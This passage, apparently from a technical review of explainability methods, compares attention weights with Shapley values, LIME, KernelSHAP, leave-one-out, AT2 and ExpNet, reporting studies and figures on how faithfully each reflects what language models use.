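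The proof doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent, because such a feature has only two values, but the same kind of mistake is still possible. In "slick but hollow", the Shapley value of "but" is −0.249, so someone who wants a higher score might delete the word, which would lower the output from −0.2 to −0.5.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values have mathematical properties people wouldn't expect of an explanation and don't match what they want from one. It advises against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

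*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be 0 for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. Here, a feature is relevant if its value belongs to some set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary members. Both problems occur in the earlier switch model, which outputs x₁ when the switch is 1 and x₂ when it is 0. If the switch is 1 and both inputs are +1, the values of the switch and x₁ together guarantee the output, and neither does alone. The switch is therefore relevant, but its Shapley value is 0. If x₂ is −1 instead, x₂ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.25.

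This is more a conflict between two definitions of importance than an error in the Shapley values. When both inputs are +1, flipping the switch changes nothing, so a score of 0 is defensible. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no variables, there are functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. It does not establish how common such functions are.

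### Measurements from 2026

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP values with the effects of direct changes inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The researchers trained a probe, a small linear classifier, to classify film review sentences as positive or negative from components of the model's hidden states. They used SHAP to score how much each of 116 components contributed to the probe's output. Then they increased each component in GPT-2 Small and measured the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word.

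The size of the SHAP values had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of these effects. The signed values had a correlation of −0.054 with the signed effects, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlations for a nonlinear probe were similar, at 0.279 and −0.157.

These figures are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because the SHAP values explain the probe, while the effects come from the language model, which may use the components differently. The SHAP values for the linear probe were exact, so estimation error can't explain its figures.

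The researchers also averaged the signed values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, this average equals the component's coefficient times the difference between the component's mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both groups came from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is probably mostly due to chance. The coefficients alone had a directional correlation of 0.410. In a separate test of 100 sentences, restricted to active components, the SHAP values for individual sentences had a small positive directional correlation of 0.144.

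Another test used edits with a known effect. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the components that had changed from the others with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520, close to chance. SHAP may therefore be worse at showing the effect of removing words than of adding them, although all these results come from one layer of one small model.

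Delaunay tested the methods on the model they were explaining. He used a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters and 100 inputs, which were sentence pairs and artificial emergency-room notes. The table shows each method's comprehensiveness (higher is better).

| Method | Sentence pairs, several answers | Sentence pairs, yes or no | Emergency notes, several answers | Emergency notes, yes or no |
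|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 0.422 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.382 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

LIME and KernelSHAP are clearly better than a random order and somewhat better than leave-one-out. The test probably favours all three because it deletes words, as they do. When Delaunay replaced words with placeholders instead of deleting them, LIME's lead over the random order in the first column shrank from 0.468 to 0.280.

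The comparison doesn't include attention, so it can't show that LIME or SHAP is better than attention. But many commercial decision models return only probabilities, so their users can't see attention weights or gradients.

A further experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness, because Delaunay knew which words the model should be using. He added a rule to the question, such as an instruction to classify a harmless note as an emergency if it contained the word "velvet", and kept only the cases where the model followed it. LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out always ranked a single trigger word first. When a note contained three trigger words and any one of them was enough, KernelSHAP's three highest-scoring words were the triggers in all 28 of its cases. On average, LIME's top three included 57% of the triggers and leave-one-out's included 64%, compared with 40% for a random order.

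Leave-one-out fails here because deleting one trigger leaves two others in place. LIME probably fails for a similar reason, since its kernel gives more weight to copies that keep most of the words, and these usually still contain a trigger. KernelSHAP gives more weight than LIME does to copies with only a few words.

These results support Bastings and Filippova's premise for KernelSHAP on short texts with simple rules, and also illustrate their doubt about single-word scores. KernelSHAP divides the credit equally between two triggers whether either word alone is enough or both are required, so its scores can't show which rule the model followed.

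### Cost on long inputs

Bastings and Filippova rejected the argument that attention is preferable because it takes little computation. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, whatever the length of the text. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* used a 25-step version of Integrated Gradients, which repeats this calculation 25 times, however long the text is.

LIME and SHAP are much slower. In the same paper, the researchers ruled out a SHAP-based measure for their main experiments because it took more than four minutes per example, and used LIME with 500 altered copies instead. Delaunay's explanations with 512 altered copies took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast decision models. On an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, they would take about 15 seconds if the model produced only one token per copy, and 4 to 41 minutes if it wrote out an answer.

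Longer inputs than these need more runs of the model. For a text of 1,000 different words, leave-one-out needs 1,001 runs, and each takes longer than on a short text. LIME and KernelSHAP have to fit about as many coefficients, so 500 versions of the text aren't enough to determine them without further assumptions, such as that most words have no effect. Users can score sentences instead of words, which leaves only 51 coefficients to fit for a text of 50 sentences. The result then no longer shows which word in a sentence mattered.

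## Making attention weights into better explanations

LIME and SHAP become slow on long inputs, whereas a network already computes its attention weights when it makes a prediction. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the weights more trustworthy. Some change how the network is trained. Others build models that can use only the words they select, or that produce their own attributions. A third group leaves the model unchanged and learns which attention heads to rely on.

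### Training hidden states to differ

The content scores in "slick but hollow" are +4, 0 and −2, so the weights matter a great deal. If the scores were −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, any set of weights would give an output between −0.3 and −0.1, and a heatmap would explain almost nothing. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that ordinary LSTMs tend towards this second situation. They measured how similar the hidden states of a text are by their conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all of them:

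$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \cos\bigl(h_t, \bar h\bigr)$$

A conicity of 1 means all the states point in the same direction. In their LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

Their remedy adds the conicity to the training loss, so the network learns to predict correctly with hidden states that differ from one another. This reduced the conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. The table compares the resulting "diverse" LSTM with an ordinary one and with a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. The last column gives the correlation between attention weights and gradients, first for the ordinary LSTM and then for the diverse one.

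| Task | Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | Accuracy, diverse LSTM | Accuracy, separate words | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.7 | 92.9 | 87.9 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1 | 58.2 | 37.4 | 0.58 → 0.75 |
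| Simple story questions (bAbI 1) | 99.1 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 0.56 → 0.91 |

The correlation rose on every dataset except SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of 65%, but a few tasks with very low starting values account for much of it. The median increase is about 31%. Neely and colleagues cite this study as an example of treating agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness, a practice they reject.

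Other tests are more informative. When the researchers erased hidden states in order of attention weight, the diverse LSTM changed its prediction after far fewer removals than the ordinary LSTM on several datasets. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the diverse LSTM's output much more. Both results show that the weights matter more to its predictions, but they concern hidden states, not words. The training rewards hidden states for differing from each other, not for describing their own words. If each hidden state described only the previous word, the states could be equally diverse, but the heatmap would colour the word after the one each state described.

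One test did involve the words themselves. For each model, the researchers trained a generator to find a short set of words Z that is enough for the correct prediction, by maximising

$$R = p_{\text{model}}(y \mid Z) - \alpha\,\lVert Z\rVert$$

where ‖Z‖ is the length of the set and α penalises long ones. On SST, the ordinary LSTM gave 35% of its attention to such words, which made up 24% of the text. The diverse LSTM gave them 62%, although they made up only 17.5%. This is good evidence that the weights had moved towards words that the model could use. The gain was not universal, however. On Amazon reviews, the share of attention rose from 35% to 40%, but the selected words also rose from 16% to 24% of the text, so the average selected word received relatively less attention than before.

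People preferred the diverse LSTM's heatmaps in 62% to 99% of cases on four datasets, and its attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The heatmaps are therefore more plausible, but they don't necessarily show more accurately what the model used, since punctuation such as an exclamation mark can be useful evidence for a prediction.

On both film review datasets, a model that processes each word separately is about as accurate as the diverse LSTM. Someone who wants readable weights for such a task could use that simpler model and avoid mixing. The diverse LSTM has a clearer advantage on tasks where words have to be interpreted together, such as answering questions about a story.

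### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to connect each hidden state to its own word. They suspected that an LSTM trained only to classify whole texts has no reason to preserve what each word was. They tried four changes: appending the word's embedding e_t to its hidden state, adding the embedding to it, having the network also guess randomly hidden words, and penalising the distance between the two vectors:

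$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

Appending or adding the embedding guarantees that the word's information is available, but not that the classifier uses it, and the rest of the hidden state can still contain information from the whole text. The penalty limits mixing more directly, but a strong enough penalty would make every hidden state a copy of its word, and the network would lose the context that an LSTM is used to capture. These methods can therefore reduce mixing but can't remove it without losing that context.

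Tutek and Šnajder conclude that their results support attention as a faithful explanation in such models. They count it in a model's favour if changing the attention weights harms its predictions, because fewer alternative explanations then remain. They also define a set of weights as faithful if it falls mostly on words a human reader would judge relevant to the task, but Jacovi and Goldberg would call this plausibility.

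Such training can't make an attention weight account for the content it multiplies, because it only changes the hidden states. The film review model already has both properties that these studies aim for: it has no mixing, and shuffling its weights often reverses the prediction. Its largest weight is still on a word with a content score of 0.

### Letting the model see only what it selected

Another approach, from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), trains two networks together. A generator reads the whole text and selects a few words, and an encoder predicts the label from those words alone. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises selections that are long or scattered.

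Joint training is difficult because choosing a word is a yes-or-no decision, which doesn't pass on gradients in the usual way. In 2020, Jain and Wallace joined Wiegreffe and Pinter, their opponents in the 2019 dispute, to propose a simpler method in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They first train an ordinary model on complete texts and score its words with attention weights or gradients. They then keep only the highest-scoring words and train a separate classifier on these excerpts. The attention weights don't have to be faithful to the first model, because they are only used to choose the excerpt.

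In this design, the final classifier receives only the excerpt shown to the user, so the other words can't affect its prediction directly. A heatmap can't guarantee this.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the selector chooses words. Suppose the selector can pass on only one word of "slick but hollow". The film model outputs +4 if that word is "slick" and −2 if it is "hollow", so the selector's choice determines whether the review is classed as favourable. The explanation "hollow" fully explains the classifier's output but not why the selector left out "slick". The switch example has the same problem in a different form.

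Jointly trained networks can also develop a private code, as L2X did when a single pixel identified a digit. Separate training makes this less likely because the first model isn't rewarded for helping the second, but leakage is still possible. The first model processes the whole text, so its choice of words can depend on its own prediction, and the classifier can learn from such patterns because it trains on the same kind of excerpts. The excerpt also doesn't show how much each of its words contributed, so a long one still needs an attribution method.

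### Exact attributions

Some recent models keep the complete input but have a structure that makes it possible to divide the output exactly. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, built a small transformer whose attention uses squared matches between queries and keys instead of the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^2}{\sum_m s_{im}^2}$$

Here s_ij measures how closely the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*. The researchers also replaced the other nonlinear steps with products. With the denominators fixed at their values for a given input, each class probability becomes a polynomial in the strengths with which the words enter the network. Integrated Gradients normally approximates an integral, but in this case it can compute the integral exactly from 100 points. The scores add up to the predicted probability minus a fixed starting share, with an error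 of at most 10⁻¹³.

Holding the denominators fixed makes this possible, but it leaves out any effect a word has through them. In the film review, the denominator is the total of the unnormalised weights. The word "but" affects the output only by increasing this total, so it gets a score of 0 when the total is fixed.

Tongloy and colleagues tested their scores on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The table shows how often deleting each method's top word changed the answer, and what share of the method's top words human annotators had highlighted. They compared their model with an ordinary softmax transformer of the same size and about the same accuracy.

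| Ranking | New model: answer changed | New model: highlighted | Softmax model: answer changed | Softmax model: highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 0.51 | 34% | 0.54 |
| Attention × gradient | 38% | 0.54 | 40% | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients (exact in the new model) | 44% | 0.52 | 32% | 0.46 |
| Gradient × input | 43% | 0.47 | 14% | 0.40 |
| Leave-one-out | 53% | 0.49 | 55% | 0.50 |

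The exact scores find an influential word more often than attention weights do in the same model. A single gradient calculation does almost as well, and leave-one-out does better, as expected on a test that deletes one word. The researchers conclude that exactness guarantees the sum of the scores but not the best ranking. The exact model was no less accurate than the softmax model, but a model that ignores word order was also about as accurate, so the task doesn't show how well the design handles relations between words.

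The highlighted column shows that agreement with human annotators can be a misleading measure of an explanation. Ranking the words from last to first, without any model, scored 0.59, higher than every method in the table. But deleting the last token changed the answer in only 6% to 8% of cases.

Steerling-8B, the language model trained on masked texts, allows a different kind of exact attribution. Madsen and colleagues inserted a layer of concepts between the transformer and the final step that scores possible output tokens. They prepared a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to represent them as separate directions. Because the layer adds up the concepts' vectors and the final step is linear, one can divide an output token's score exactly among the concepts and a remainder for information that no labelled concept covers.

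This shows which concepts raised a token's score, but not why the transformer activated them, because the activation happens in the layers below. The score can be divided exactly among the concepts but not among the input words, for which the model relies on masking.

### The claim that no gap remains

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, makes a much stronger claim about attention itself. The idea is to divide a text into blocks of related words and train the network to keep attention within or near these blocks. The training loss includes a penalty

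$$\sum_{\ell}\lambda(\ell)\sum_{h,i,j} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\; d\bigl(\text{block}(i), \text{block}(j)\bigr), \qquad \lambda(\ell) = \left(\frac{\ell}{11}\right)^5$$

where *d* is the distance between two blocks and ℓ runs from 0 to 11 over the layers of GPT-2 Small. The penalty is nearly zero in the early layers and reaches full strength in the last. Diederich writes that when the model attends to a block, that attention contributes directly to the prediction, so "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism".

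The weights are part of the mechanism here, as they are in every attention network, including the film review model with its weight of 0.6 on "but". The penalty affects only where the attention goes, not the value vectors, so a block can still have a large weight and contribute little. Since the early layers are practically unconstrained, the hidden states that reach the last layer may also contain information from any earlier word.

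The reported measurements don't test the claim either. They cover how well the model predicts text, how spread out its attention is, and how much of that attention follows the block structure, which Diederich calls fidelity. None of them measures whether removing a heavily weighted block changes the output. The recommended model predicts text almost as well as the ordinary one (a perplexity of 7.87 compared with 7.57, where lower is better), but its attention is hardly different. Its fidelity is 0.194, compared with 0.119 for the ordinary model and 0.509 when the penalty is equally strong in every layer, and its attention is no more concentrated than the ordinary model's.

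The sentence in the paper's example begins with "The neural network" and ends with "safety alert." In the last layer, where the penalty is strongest, 58.4% of the final full stop's attention goes to the first block and only 18.2% to its own. Diederich takes this to mean that the model bases its decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. An attention sink is at least as likely an explanation, since the first block contains the first token. A removal test or the length of the value vectors could distinguish the two explanations. Diederich acknowledges that the paper's measures don't directly assess interpretability and that people still need to evaluate the method, but their evaluation would again test plausibility.

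### Learning which heads to use

The remaining approach is to leave the model unchanged and test whether its attention weights can predict the effects of removing parts of the input. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start by observing that some heads are much more useful than others. In one example, a small language model lists a football player's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head puts large weights on exactly these three numbers in the source text, while others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the weights over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

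Their method, AT2, therefore gives each head its own coefficient. For a passage *i* of the input, it adds up the weights that a head puts on the passage's tokens and averages this sum over the tokens of the generated sentence. With θ for the coefficient of a head and *a* for this average, the passage's score is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 needs 1,024 coefficients for it.

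Suppose there are only two heads, and one gives two passages weights of 0.7 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both passages have an average attention of 0.45. If the heads' weights are instead multiplied by coefficients of 0.1 and 2 and added, the first passage scores 0.47 and the second scores 1.61.

The researchers fitted the coefficients to the measured effects of removing tokens. For each of 2,000 training examples, they made 32 altered versions of the input, removing each token with a probability of one half. To remove a token, they blocked all attention to it in every layer and head, so that no information from it could reach the output. They then measured how likely the model was to generate the same sentence. They trained the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as strongly as possible with the log-odds of this probability. The coefficients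 stay the same for all later inputs, while the attention weights change.

To test AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and measured how much the sentence's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients. They also compared it with direct removal, which fits a new linear model to each text, as LIME does. AT2 performed about as well as direct removal, even when direct removal used many altered versions of the text. This also held for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself.

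| | Average attention | AT2 | Direct removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost per model | none | about 64,000 runs | none |
| Cost per explanation | almost none | less than half a run | at least 32 runs for similar accuracy |
| Measured removals used | none | on the training examples | on the text being explained |

After about 2,000 explanations, the compute saved therefore equals the compute used in training. The figure of less than half a run already includes recomputing the attention weights, which many efficient implementations don't store.

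AT2 has an advantage on these tests because they measure what it learned to predict, the effects of removing parts of the input. The tests therefore measure how well AT2 predicts those effects, not whether removal is the right standard. Cohen-Wang and colleagues limit their claim of faithfulness to these effects. They also found that keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved a model's answers to questions about several documents, which is indirect evidence that the discarded passages mostly weren't needed.

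The AT2 paper calls attention "an imperfect proxy" for two reasons. First, AT2 adds up separate scores, which ignores interactions between tokens, so it can't show that two passages matter only together. Second, attention helps the model predict the whole distribution of possible next tokens. A model that assigns "cat" and "dog" almost equal probability may attend to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

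*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for images. It takes the average attention that each head gives an image region and uses these averages to predict the effect of removing the region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, that is 1,152 averages per region. The training data include only cases the model answered correctly, so the method may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need an explanation.

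### Learning from human highlights

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, also learns token scores from attention but uses a different target. For each token, the method, ExpNet, takes the attention weights to and from the classification token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer. A very small neural network turns these 24 numbers into the probability that the token is important.

Words are labelled important because a person or a language model highlighted them, not because their effects were measured. For hate speech, the training labels are words that people marked as reasons. For film reviews and grammatical errors, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked the words. According to the main text, two people independently produced the test labels for these two tasks, but according to the appendix, they checked a subset of labels that the language model had generated.

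ExpNet was tested on each task after training on the other two. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the test labels.

| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best other method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

On grammatical errors, random marking did better than all twelve established methods, so beating them on that task means little. The other methods also had to mark a fixed number of tokens in every text, while ExpNet could mark any number. On a measure that doesn't depend on how many tokens are marked, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

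Even a perfect score would only show that ExpNet's highlights resemble those in the labels. Mihaila defends this choice by arguing that removal tests are unreliable and that agreement with people matters most where the stakes are high. But no annotator would mark "Posting" as a reason, even though one classifier recognised atheist posts by that word. So a method trained on annotators' reasons would probably learn to ignore the pattern that reveals this fault. AT2 could find the fault, because removing the word changes the output.

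### Information about an effect is not the effect

AT2's success shows that attention weights together contain a lot of information about which parts of the input matter, but not that any single weight measures an effect. A weight of 0.3 predicts a large effect in a head with a large coefficient and almost none in a head with a coefficient near zero. The weight alone doesn't indicate which kind of head it comes from, so AT2 learns the coefficients from 64,000 runs with parts of the input removed.

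The film review model has only one head, so AT2 would have one coefficient. If the coefficient were positive, the ranking would stay the same, with "but" first. If it were negative, the ranking would be reversed, with "slick" first and "but" last. Leave-one-out ranks "hollow" first, which no single coefficient could do. AT2 needs many heads whose roles stay fairly constant across texts, so that a coefficient can stand in for the content that a head usually passes on.

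ExpNet's results include an even clearer case of a weight that is informative but has no effect. On hate speech, the weights from ordinary tokens to the classification token predicted the human highlights better on their own (0.503) than the weights in the other direction (0.484). Yet in BERT's last layer, these weights only affect the hidden states of the ordinary tokens. The classifier uses only the hidden state of the classification token, so changing all of these weights would not change BERT's prediction.
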